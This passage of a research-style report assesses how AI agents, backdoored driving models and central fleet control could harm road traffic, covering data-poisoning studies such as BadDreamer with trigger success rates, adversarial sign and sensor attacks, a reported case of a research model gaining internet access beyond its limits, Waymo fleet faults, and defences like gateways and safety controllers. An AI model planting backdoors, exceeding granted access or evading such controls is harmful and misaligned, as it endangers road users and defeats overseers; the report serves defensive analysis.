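There is much less public evidence about AI agents in operations. Barra's figure covers the writing of code and does not show whether GM lets AI agents approve updates, manage servers or send commands to cars. Those permissions matter more than the share of code an agent writes, because a person still has to accept changes that an agent can only propose, but that safeguard is gone if the agent can also release them, even if it writes little code.

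Restrictions on an agent may also fail in practice. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The episode did not involve vehicles, and limited internet access is far less than control of a carmaker's back end. But building and containing such models is OpenAI's main business, so a carmaker that gives agents access to its servers has little reason to assume that its own restrictions will hold better.

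### Driving models with hidden behaviour

A driving model already influences steering and speed in every car that runs it, so an attacker only has to change the model or mislead it. The EU assessment's top risks include both. In one scenario, a hostile state interferes with training, perhaps so that the car could serve as a weapon at a chosen moment or after a particular command. In the other, an attacker uses adversarial inputs, which are designed to make an AI misread its surroundings.

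The assessment also warns that an attacker who has entered another part of the vehicle could move from there into the systems that make driving decisions.

Researchers have shown several times that they can mislead driving systems from outside the car. The NIS Cooperation Group cites a 2018 study in which stickers on road signs fooled image-recognition models. In 2020, researchers hid a road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a carmaker's autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. In 2025, another team showed that it could deceive a car's laser sensors from 110 metres away while the car was travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. These methods leave the model itself unchanged, so they affect only cars that pass the attacker's equipment or altered sign.

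The group said that no direct attack on on-board AI had been recorded by January 2026. It presumably meant malicious attacks, since the same passage lists these demonstrations.

#### What the backdoor experiments found

Evidence on the training scenario comes mostly from laboratories. In a typical experiment, researchers alter a small share of a model's training examples, a method called data poisoning. They then measure how often the trigger produces the hidden behaviour, how often that behaviour appears without the trigger, and how well the model does its normal job. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies all three measures to a model that answers questions about road scenes. If a backdoor works well, a manufacturer that tests only normal driving will see nothing unusual.

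In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) tested a driving system with two parts. One predicts from camera images how the scene ahead will develop, and the other uses that prediction to plan the car's path. The researchers altered about 1,400 (5 per cent) of the 28,130 clips used to train the predicting part. As a result, that part learned to predict a clear road whenever a particular kind of delivery rider was approaching.

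When the rider was in view, the system planned to drive on in 90.3 per cent of cases where it should have slowed, yielded or stopped. Otherwise, it performed about as well as a clean version. The training data for the planning part was clean, so a company that checked only that data would have found nothing wrong.

The experiment used recorded video and no real car, so it shows that the system made dangerous plans, not that it would have hit anyone. A production car might have a separate emergency braking system that reacted to the rider.

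Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, tested driving agents in a simulator, where a mistake could affect the rest of the run. Poisoned training data taught the agents to turn left or brake suddenly when two nearby vehicles moved in a particular pattern. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, agents trained to turn left failed to reach their destination in 56 to 100 per cent of runs with the trigger pattern, depending on the pattern and the difficulty of the route. Clean agents failed in 0 to 23 per cent.

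With no trigger present, the poisoned agents failed in 15 to 34 per cent of runs on the medium and hard routes, compared with 18 to 23 per cent for clean agents. A careful tester might notice the difference, but could easily attribute it to ordinary weakness on difficult roads. The simulator gave the agents tidy information about their surroundings instead of raw sensor data, so the result is harder to apply to a real car.

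Two other studies suggest that the problem is not confined to one kind of model or to simulation:

- *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes physical tests in four real driving scenarios with a traffic cone as the trigger. The backdoor continued to work from different angles and in different conditions. Lane detection is only one part of driving, so this is still short of control over a car.
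- *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows that a reflection in the camera image can make a model give extremely long answers. Its accuracy on normal images barely changes. The danger is delay, because a correct answer may arrive too late to be useful.

Attackers may also need less poisoned data than before. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), poisoning 1 per cent of the training demonstrations made robot-control models carry out the attacker's chosen task in 78.2 per cent of trials where the trigger was present, compared with 15.5 per cent for the best earlier method. The paper didn't test driving models, so this result is better evidence of where the research is going than of what would happen in a car.

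#### From one model to a fleet

An outside attacker would first need access to the training data. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker works for a data-labeling contractor, and they note that driving companies routinely use such contractors. A manufacturer acting under pressure from its government would already have access to the whole training process.

The altered model could then reach every car through a normal update. But the triggers in the driving experiments were objects, reflections or vehicles close to the car, so they would affect only the cars that encountered them. The EU scenario of a chosen moment or command would require a trigger that reaches many cars at once, which none of these experiments tested.

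Backdoors are hard to detect, even for a company looking for them. Chen and colleagues tried two defences during training. Smoothing the recorded paths of vehicles cut the failure rate for sudden braking from 100 per cent to between 21 and 31 per cent, but had no effect on the left turn. Limiting the influence of unusual training examples left the failure rate at 100 per cent in every case.

Other defences with better published results may still fail in practice. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on defences against backdoors, found that researchers often rely on simple datasets and weak attackers. Many don't test their defences against an attacker who knows about them and adapts.

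### The Waymo school bus violations

A fault can spread through a driverless fleet without an attacker. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses because of a change the company had made to its own software. The incident was not a compromise or evidence of hostile aims, but it shows how cars in a fleet can share a fault and how hard it can be to confirm a repair.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. Waymo intended its cars to do this and also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, it changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was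 still out. The software had wrongly given keeping out of the bus's way priority over waiting for it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, dates the first known case to 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the defect in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

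Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car started moving while a student was crossing, and that schools in Atlanta recorded six. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is true, a single software release gave thousands of Waymo cars the same fault, a problem that doesn't arise with human drivers, who make mistakes separately.

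#### Did the repair work?

Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks, far faster than Fiat Chrysler could repair its Jeeps by post. But reports of violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry is not a finding against the company, and NHTSA will use it to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

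The public figures don't show whether the software fix lowered the rate of violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden. Without it, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry, and Waymo's fleet was growing. The rate could therefore have fallen even if most violations came after the fix.

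Waymo says it has had no citations since March. This is mildly reassuring, but a car can break the law without being cited, as happened in the first known case.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows another difficulty. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent its remote assistants a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

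In that incident, the November update may have worked as Waymo intended, since the car stopped and waited. A person then gave a wrong answer, which led to the same violation for a different reason. Counting violations before and after an update is therefore not enough to show whether the update fixed the original fault.

Investigators knew what kind of mistake to look for, and Waymo had described its cause. Someone checking a model for a planted backdoor might know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it produces. Confirming that a backdoor had been removed would therefore probably be harder than confirming this repair.

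### The assistant in the cabin

An in-car assistant turns spoken requests into actions, such as changing the temperature or setting a destination. It can use only the functions the manufacturer connects to it. A compromised assistant would need a route through the gateway to affect the brakes or steering, and the control units might still reject its messages.

That barrier varies between cars, as the 2014 Jeep and Audi's separate hardware showed. Past hacks of radios and infotainment systems suggest what an intruder might do from the computer that runs an assistant, but they are not evidence that anyone has used an assistant to do it.

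An attacker might be able to trick an assistant through material it processes, such as a message or web page. If the assistant runs on the manufacturer's servers, a change to one model could affect every car that uses it. For now, the likely harm is limited to what the assistant is allowed to do, which might include unlocking a door or giving a driver bad directions. The risk would grow if manufacturers connected assistants to more of the car.

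### The dispatcher

An AI dispatcher could strand cars or send them to the wrong places much more easily than it could make them crash, because each car's own driving system should block dangerous manoeuvres.

But the driving system is an imperfect barrier. In 2026, Waymo recalled software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Before a permanent repair was ready, the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. Waymo issued another recall because its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. It restricted freeway driving while it worked on a repair, according to a separate NHTSA notice.

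These restrictions are a sensible use of central control. They also make the cars' safety depend partly on rules about where and when the fleet may operate. An AI with authority to change those rules would have far more influence than one that only assigned trips.

The closest thing to an incident in this position is the wrong answer in Austin, where a human assistant in a distant office gave a stopped car mistaken information and the car started moving again. That error affected one car. If an operator used an AI to answer such questions, the AI could repeat the same mistake with every car that sent a similar image. There is no public evidence that a compromised or misaligned AI has done this.

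### Why hasn't it happened already?

The strongest reason for scepticism is that no one is known to have used remote access to cars to injure people on a large scale. People have had ways to slow or disable cars remotely for more than 15 years, and criminals, hostile states and angry employees have had some of the same opportunities. Even the Texas dealership case led to no reported injuries.

This suggests that lack of intelligence was not the main obstacle. Most thieves want a car they can sell, and most employees don't want to hurt strangers. An AI would also need access, and would face the same signatures, gateways and physical limits as a person. The argument is a good reason not to assume that every new flaw will lead to disaster, but it is less convincing as a forecast because AI may change several of the conditions behind that record.

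Attacks on cars have often taken experts weeks or months. If AI can do more of this work, people with less skill or money could attempt these attacks, and attackers could examine manufacturers that were previously not worth the effort. The recent work on cryptography supports this, but applying it to vehicle fleets is an inference.

Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws in their own systems. They also have an advantage on servers, where one repair can protect every customer within hours. Older cars that rarely receive updates would benefit least. It is therefore uncertain whether making flaws easier to find helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer may differ between a company's website and a ten-year-old control unit.

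**Speed.** The manufacturer took four days to open an investigation into the faulty Jeep update of October 2025. An AI that could work on many accounts at once might finish an attack before anyone understood the first complaints. This is also an inference. Even a fast AI would have to wait for downloads and for cars to regain signal, and unusual network traffic might alert the company.

Lost sales and the threat of prison may not deter a misaligned AI, but they give the people who build and deploy it a reason to be careful. That helps only if those people can recognise a problem and stop the system in time, and no one has tested whether they could do so with a misaligned AI acting through a vehicle fleet.

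The sceptic's point about access is much weaker for an AI that a company installs to write code, drive cars or manage a fleet than for an outside intruder, because the company gives the AI that access. The reassuring record also comes largely from years when people did most of this work. GM's largely AI-written driving system, for example, is not due in customers' cars until 2028, so it has no record of driving on public roads without test supervisors.

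## How much physical harm could one fleet-wide action cause?

An action that made thousands of moving vehicles swerve or speed up together could kill many people, but nobody has publicly shown that this is possible. In the fleet-wide events on record, cars have failed to start and hundreds of driverless taxis have stopped in traffic. Those stoppages led to rear-end collisions and delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, but there are no reported deaths.

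### Cars that won't start, stop in traffic or drive dangerously

A car that won't start harms people mostly by preventing trips. Other vehicles may run into a car that stops in traffic, and the stopped car may block an ambulance. A car that drives dangerously can kill people directly.

| Outcome | Has happened across a fleet | Shown only in single test vehicles | Not shown publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
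| Will not start | More than 100 cars in Texas in 2010; hundreds of Porsches in Russia in 2025 | Nothing beyond the fleet cases | A large manufacturer's whole fleet immobilised at once |
| Stops in traffic | Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan; some Jeeps after a faulty update | An outsider cutting the drive of a moving car | An outsider stopping many moving cars at once |
| Drives dangerously | Driving faults shared by every Waymo, which appeared one car at a time | An outsider braking or steering a moving car | Many cars braking, swerving or speeding up together on command |

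Waymo's cars have shared faults other than the school bus violations. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Earlier that month, California regulators had called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways, and Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Each car failed only when it encountered a closed lane or an officer directing traffic, so the danger was spread over weeks and many places.

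Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* argues that mass immobilisation is a more realistic threat than remote driving, because an attacker would have to defeat several layers of security to reach the steering or brakes. The record so far supports this. But remote driving could still matter more, despite being less likely, if it would be far deadlier.

### How many stopped cars would block a city?

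*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), by Skanda Vivek and colleagues, models traffic in Manhattan just after a hack disables many cars at once. The team first simulated individual cars on a multi-lane road. Drivers can get around one stopped car, but a row of stopped cars across every lane blocks the road. The team used this to develop a formula for the chance that a street is blocked, then applied it to Manhattan's street network.

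The formula comes from percolation theory, which studies when a network of paths breaks into separate pieces. A fairly small increase in stopped cars can take traffic from passable to blocked, as a simplified example (not the paper's own) shows. A two-lane street 100 metres long is divided into ten stretches of 10 metres, and there are 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane. Each lane then has about a 10 per cent chance of a stopped car in any given stretch. The chance that both lanes are blocked in the same stretch is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and the chance that this happens somewhere along the street is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With twice as many stopped cars, that chance rises to about 34 per cent.

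The paper puts the threshold for Manhattan at about 13 disabled vehicles per kilometre of lane, or one every 77 metres. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) expresses the results as shares of traffic. If 20 per cent of cars stalled at rush hour, the city would split into small areas cut off from one another, and nobody could drive across town. At 10 per cent, traffic would inch along and emergency vehicles could not get through quickly. On quieter daytime streets, 20 per cent would have to stall to delay emergency vehicles, because there are fewer cars on the road.

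These are shares of all cars on the road, connected or not. If 40 per cent of cars were connected, a hack would have to stall half of them to reach the 20 per cent threshold. If 80 per cent were connected, stalling a quarter of them would be enough.

In the model, disabled cars are scattered at random and each street is either open or blocked. The model also leaves out the spread of jams from blocked streets to neighbouring ones, so the paper treats its result as an upper bound on the number of cars needed.

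*Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a later model by Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, added the spreading jams. In this model, slowdowns grow with time, so even a low share of hacked cars eventually causes serious gridlock. The study extends the same team's first model but doesn't test it against real traffic. Both models leave out responses that could ease the gridlock, such as drivers and police pushing stopped cars aside, or people staying at home when they hear about the jam. The upper bound is therefore most convincing for the first minutes after a hack.

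The team proposes dividing connected cars among about 20 separate networks. If the networks were equal in size, an intruder in one would reach 5 per cent of connected cars, which is below both thresholds.

### What happened when real fleets stopped

| Event | Vehicles | Duration | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, 1 September 2022 | Several dozen taxis with human drivers | About 40 minutes, according to the taxi company; three hours in other accounts | Traffic jam; the company's statement mentions no effect on emergency services |
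| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | 829 Waymos in the affected area | Service suspended from early evening until the next afternoon | Ambulance delayed by 40 minutes; two fire responses hindered |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | About 80 to 100, or more | From about 9 p.m. into the early hours | Rear-end collisions; police and staff had to get passengers out |
| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Dozens of Waymos | Hours | Blocked traffic; no injuries |
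| San Francisco, 18 November 2026 | Several Waymos | Temporary pause in service | Traffic jams on flooded streets |

#### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars stood in the road while they waited for a reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks.

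The most detailed figures come from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator that uses Waymo's data and the city's records. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco explains. The car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of cases. The other 4 per cent is about 64 stops, which is consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

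The delayed ambulance was on its way to a call when it encountered a disabled Waymo. Staff rang Waymo's first-responder hotline at 5.28 p.m. and rang again at 5.55 to ask when help would arrive. SFMTA does not report whether the patient was harmed. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another Waymo to make room for more crews, and a third Waymo blocked a unit on its way to a separate fire. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold.

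Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Waymo said it suspended service at 5.55 p.m., but reports about its cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Mission Local (2025) reported that the fleet was back on the roads on Sunday afternoon. It is still unclear how long the worst blockages lasted, because Waymo declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026.

#### Wuhan and later stoppages

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8.57 p.m. that driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer who put the number of taxis at 100 or more.

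The cars probably stopped because of a safety feature. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, they lost contact with the company's cloud servers and then stopped where they were, as their software prescribed. Some were on ring roads and other main routes, and drivers behind them could not always avoid a collision. Police initially mentioned only a suspected system failure, so the commentary's explanation is plausible but not an official finding.

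Passengers struggled to get help because the emergency buttons in the cars failed and the customer service lines were busy, according to TechNode (2026). The doors opened, but some people hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, as GDN Online reports, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, but this was partly luck, because cars that stop without warning on fast roads can cause crashes.

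Chinese authorities suspended robotaxi permits for several months, until July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in early August, about four months after the failure, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Everyday events triggered the two later San Francisco stoppages. On 4 July, Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). They blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service after a storm flooded streets and the cars could not get through (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). By then, federal regulators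 had already pressed the industry to keep its cars out of the way of fire engines and ambulances (Leong, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, 2026).

#### The false taxi orders in Moscow

The Moscow incident is the only case in the table with an attacker. Someone abused a flaw in Yandex Taxi, a ride-hailing app, to send several dozen drivers to the same part of the city. Newsweek quotes the company as saying it had fixed the flaw. Yandex said drivers lost about 40 minutes in traffic, according to TaxiPoint, while The Runway, an Australian air force site, repeats a figure of three hours. Both figures could be right, since a jam can last longer than any one driver's wait in it, but Yandex also had a reason to understate the incident.

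The attacker needed only false bookings, because the drivers trusted the app, and did not touch the cars' software. A driverless fleet would probably be just as easy to mislead if its dispatch software accepted such bookings.

#### How the events compare with the model

None of these events tests the Manhattan model, because none disabled cars at random across a city, but the model's threshold of 13 vehicles per kilometre of lane is still useful for judging scale. At that density, 829 cars could block about 64 kilometres of lane, but only if they all stopped at once and stayed put. The 100 cars in Wuhan would cover less than 8 kilometres. Both events were probably far below the level at which the model predicts citywide gridlock, and much of the congestion in San Francisco must have come from the dark traffic lights.

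Even so, an ambulance was 40 minutes late. The model's 10 per cent threshold is the point at which emergency vehicles struggle to get anywhere in the city. One badly placed car can delay an ambulance long before that point, so the threshold is not a safe level.

### What limits the harm today

Most cars are parked at any given moment. A car driven for an hour a day is parked 96 per cent of the time. If someone sent a harmful command to a million such cars, about 42,000 would be on the road on average, though more at busy times. The parked cars might not start the next morning, but they couldn't crash.

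A human driver can often cope when a car fails. When the faulty update of October 2025 made some Jeeps lose power in traffic, the manufacturer knew of no injuries, presumably because most drivers steered out of the way. Drivers can also push a dead car to the kerb or ignore an order that makes no sense.

Mechanical brakes protect well against software failure but less well against compromised or misaligned software. In most cars the pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the wheels, so the brakes still work if the software or the power fails, though the driver has to press harder. But the same fluid passes through valves that the car's electronics control, for example to prevent skidding, and the researchers who hacked the Jeep in 2015 could disable its brakes.

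The mix of brands on the road limits the harm from an attack on one manufacturer. If its cars make up 15 per cent of traffic, stopping all of them would not reach the model's threshold for total gridlock, but it would pass the lower threshold for emergency vehicles. A flaw at a supplier that serves several brands would weaken this protection.

Finally, cars without a signal might get a harmful command only after the first failures had alerted the manufacturer.

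### What changes as driverless fleets grow

Driverless fleets weaken nearly all of these protections. Robotaxis earn money by driving, so fewer of them are parked. They have nobody at the wheel to steer out of the way, and some models have no brake pedal. A single company may run most of the driverless cars in a city, all with the same software.

A stopped car is also harder to remove when it has no driver. According to SFMTA, firefighters blocked by a driverless car first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may hand over control so a firefighter can drive the car away.

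A lost connection can itself cause harm. The cars in Wuhan apparently stopped because they had lost their connection, whereas an ordinary car would have kept driving. A draft Chinese standard would require driverless cars to handle a lost connection sensibly on their own, which would help as long as they can find a safe place to stop.

The harm also depends on how many people are available to help. If a power cut like San Francisco's affected ten times as many Waymos, and the same share got stuck, crews would have to retrieve about 640 cars. Waits would grow faster than the fleet unless Waymo also hired more assistants and hotline staff. Waymo has since changed how its cars handle power cuts and says it has trained more hotline staff, so a similar power cut might now cause less disruption.

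One advantage of central control is that the operator can stop the whole fleet at once. In December 2025 Waymo told all its San Francisco cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Nobody could have done that with 829 human drivers. But it works only while the central systems are running and under the operator's control, and an attacker who controlled them could withhold the order.

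### The estimate of 3,000 deaths

In 2019 Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, warned that a fleet-wide hack at rush hour in major US cities could kill about 3,000 people, the same number as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimate was widely reported. According to SecurityWeek, the group's sources were unnamed car industry technologists. Manila Bulletin (2019) was more cautious than most headlines, writing that the experts had "speculated".

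The estimate assumes that an attacker who can reach a car over the internet can also make it crash. One of the group's whistleblowers argued that anyone could do over the internet what an owner can do with a phone, such as start the engine, switch on the air conditioning or find the car. None of these would kill people in traffic, and no researcher has publicly shown that such functions can be used to steer or brake a car.

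The toll also depends on how many cars are moving and what share of crashes are fatal. Reaching 3,000 deaths would take 300,000 crashes if one in a hundred killed one person, or 30,000 if one in ten did. Nobody has good evidence for either rate, because crashes in which thousands of cars fail together might be much worse than ordinary ones, or much milder if traffic is crawling. Rush hour puts more cars on the road, but many of them are moving slowly.

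The true figure could also be higher than 3,000. About 20 per cent of American cars were connected in 2019, and the share is much larger now. The estimate counts only deaths from the hack itself, and a long blockage could add deaths among people waiting for an ambulance. The NIS Cooperation Group links attacks on vehicle control systems to loss of life. That is a sound judgement about how badly a single attack could end, but it does not support any particular death toll for a fleet.

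## Which isolation measures limit what central control can do?

An isolation measure is a technical or organisational barrier that limits what one system, person or AI can make vehicles do. The most dependable measures are in the vehicle, because they keep working even when an intruder or a misaligned AI controls the manufacturer's servers. Measures at the manufacturer, such as releasing updates in stages, mainly limit how many vehicles one failure can affect. Nobody has publicly tested these measures against an attack on a whole fleet, so the evidence comes from single vehicles, laboratory studies and accidents.

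### Gateways that pass only listed messages

A gateway protects best when it drops every message that isn't on a list of permitted ones. For example, the list can include unlock requests from the telematics unit to the door-lock network but exclude braking requests, which no ordinary remote service needs. If the gateway used a list of forbidden messages instead, engineers would have to predict each attack to block it.

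*Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary guidance from the US regulator NHTSA, recommends strict lists of this kind and limits on connections between wireless parts and the systems for braking, steering, propulsion and power management. The example layout in *Process-Mining of Hypertraces* (2026) follows the same idea, with battery management and automated driving on the protected side of the gateway and the telematics unit on the other. But a layout doesn't show what the gateway lets through. Yutong, for instance, had remote access to its bus's battery and power controls.

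AI has begun to help write these lists. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) describes how Navarra and colleagues used a language model to turn a risk analysis into gateway rules, each linked to the risk behind it. A reviewer can follow those links to look for missing or overly permissive rules, which would be useful if the model had made a mistake or an attacker had tampered with it. Navarra's rules all apply at the gateway, while the paper's own, newer method can enforce one security goal at two points, so a single badly configured device would not necessarily leave a gap.

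A filter checks the type of a message but not whether its content is true. *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang et al., 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, gives the example of an attacker who controls the brake unit and sends false brake readings. The messages come from the right unit and have the right label, so the only way to catch them is to compare the readings with what the rest of the car is doing, which remains a hard problem.

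Attackers can also compromise the gateway itself, as two Tesla hacks showed, so a second barrier behind it is worth having. *CAN Disabler* (2026) proposes hardware that holds a list of the messages each control unit may send. An intruder who took over the radio's software still could not send brake messages from the radio. The list needs a secure update process, because new software may need new messages, and anyone who can rewrite the list can remove the protection.

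Another option is a guardian, a small device between a control unit and the bus that can physically disconnect the unit. This works against more kinds of attack but needs extra hardware for every unit it protects. Another design uses relays at a few points on the bus to find the section with the attacker and disconnect it. This also requires expensive changes to the car, and Serag and colleagues point out that it could disconnect healthy units along with the attacking one. It also wouldn't make sense to shut down the brake unit because it was interfering with the radio.

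Newer networks won't remove the need for these barriers. The review found that most security problems in the original CAN standard would probably carry over to three likely successors. Its mathematical analysis of the optional security features for two of these successors showed that the features protect against an outsider who lacks the keys, but not against a compromised control unit that already has them. The review still describes CAN as easier to secure than its reputation suggests.

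Less evidence is available on the gateways in production cars. *Man-in-the-OBD* (2022) notes that suppliers such as Bosch advertised gateways with built-in firewalls, but that published research on firewalls inside vehicles was very limited. The shift to a few powerful computers may also weaken isolation, because only software separates functions that run on the same computer. Sghaier and colleagues warn that intruders could start in the infotainment system and reach safety functions such as collision avoidance.

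### Vehicles that refuse unsafe commands

A control unit can reject a command that would be dangerous in the car's current state, whoever sent it. An engine-stop command might work only when the car is stationary. NHTSA gives the example of a workshop test that switches off individual brakes. The car could allow the test only at low speed, never on all the brakes at once, and only for a limited time.

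Checks on vehicle speed limited the 2015 attack on the Jeep, but the researchers later bypassed them using a wired connection to the car. These checks depend on the speed reading, which an attacker on a shared network may be able to fake. NHTSA therefore suggests giving critical sensors their own connection to the unit that relies on them.

Cars can apply the same principle to updates. Slides by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, list requirements for over-the-air updates. The car must have enough power to finish the installation, and it must not be drivable during an installation that would be unsafe on the move. These rules prevent updates from being installed at an unsafe time, but they don't stop a bad update that installs successfully and causes problems later.

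Making cars refuse remote commands while moving can also conflict with services that customers want. General Motors can slow a stolen car only because the car accepts that command while moving. A manufacturer that sells such a service can still limit the damage by designing the command to slow the car gradually without affecting the brakes or steering, as General Motors did.

### Independent limits on driving software

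Refusing individual commands is not enough when the driving software itself is at fault, because that software adjusts the steering and speed many times a second. An independent safety controller is a separate computer between the driving software and the steering and brakes. It passes on only requests that stay within fixed limits.

If the controller limits sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the tightest curve it allows has a radius in metres equal to the square of the speed in metres per second, divided by 3. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the radius is about 33 metres, which is enough for a street corner. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it is 300 metres. The controller would therefore block a violent swerve on a motorway while still allowing normal turns in town.

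On a straight road, even the steering needed for a gentle motorway curve would carry a car 3.5 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, in roughly 1.5 seconds. A simple steering limit can therefore prevent a skid or a rollover but still allow a collision with the car alongside. To prevent that collision, the controller enforcing the limit has to know where the lane and the other vehicles are, so it needs its own sensors and perception software. These add cost, and a controller that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may cause a rear-end collision.

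Such a controller would be one of the few defences against a backdoor in a driving model, like the one in the BadDreamer experiment, provided the controller did not use the model's poisoned predictions.

The controller also has to be independent of the people and systems that update the driving software. If one update can rewrite both the controller and the driving software, an intruder or AI able to issue that update can remove the limits. A manufacturer could prevent this by using separate signing keys for the controller, or by allowing changes to it only in a workshop. Correcting a mistaken limit would then take longer.

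*Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree* (Mollah, Wang and Fang, 2025) lists 12 defences, including gateways, plausibility checks on commands to the brakes and steering, and a second AI that repeats the first one's work. The researchers score each step of an attack from 0 (most secure) to 1 (most vulnerable). A step with no countermeasure scores 1, and a step with one countermeasure and no intrusion detection scores 0.5, whether the countermeasure is antivirus software or a gateway. The researchers assigned these weights themselves, so the scores help to find undefended steps but don't measure how well any defence works in a car.

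### Brakes and stop controls that need no network

Most cars have hydraulic brakes, which still work when the software or the power fails. Brake-by-wire designs replace the fluid with an electrical signal, so the manufacturer has to add backup electronics and power to give the same protection.

A driverless vehicle needs a way for people to stop it on the spot, such as a button wired directly to the brakes and the drive power. The direct wiring is important because a button that only contacts the operator is of little use during a network failure. The emergency buttons in Wuhan's driverless taxis failed when the taxis stopped in traffic.

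A local stop control can't help with a vehicle that won't start. A bus company that fears a mass shutdown needs a way to start and drive its buses without permission from a remote server. That would weaken protection against theft, since a thief could use the same method. The trade-off is probably worth it for buses in a guarded depot, and less so for an expensive car parked on the street.

### Firewalls in the operator's hands

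The measures described so far depend on the manufacturer to build the barrier. An operator that doesn't fully trust the manufacturer can add its own barrier between the vehicle's modem and the rest of the vehicle. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*, updated in June 2026, says the company can now monitor and delay signals before they reach its buses. At that time, Ruter was still developing its firewalls and planned to test more vehicles that year.

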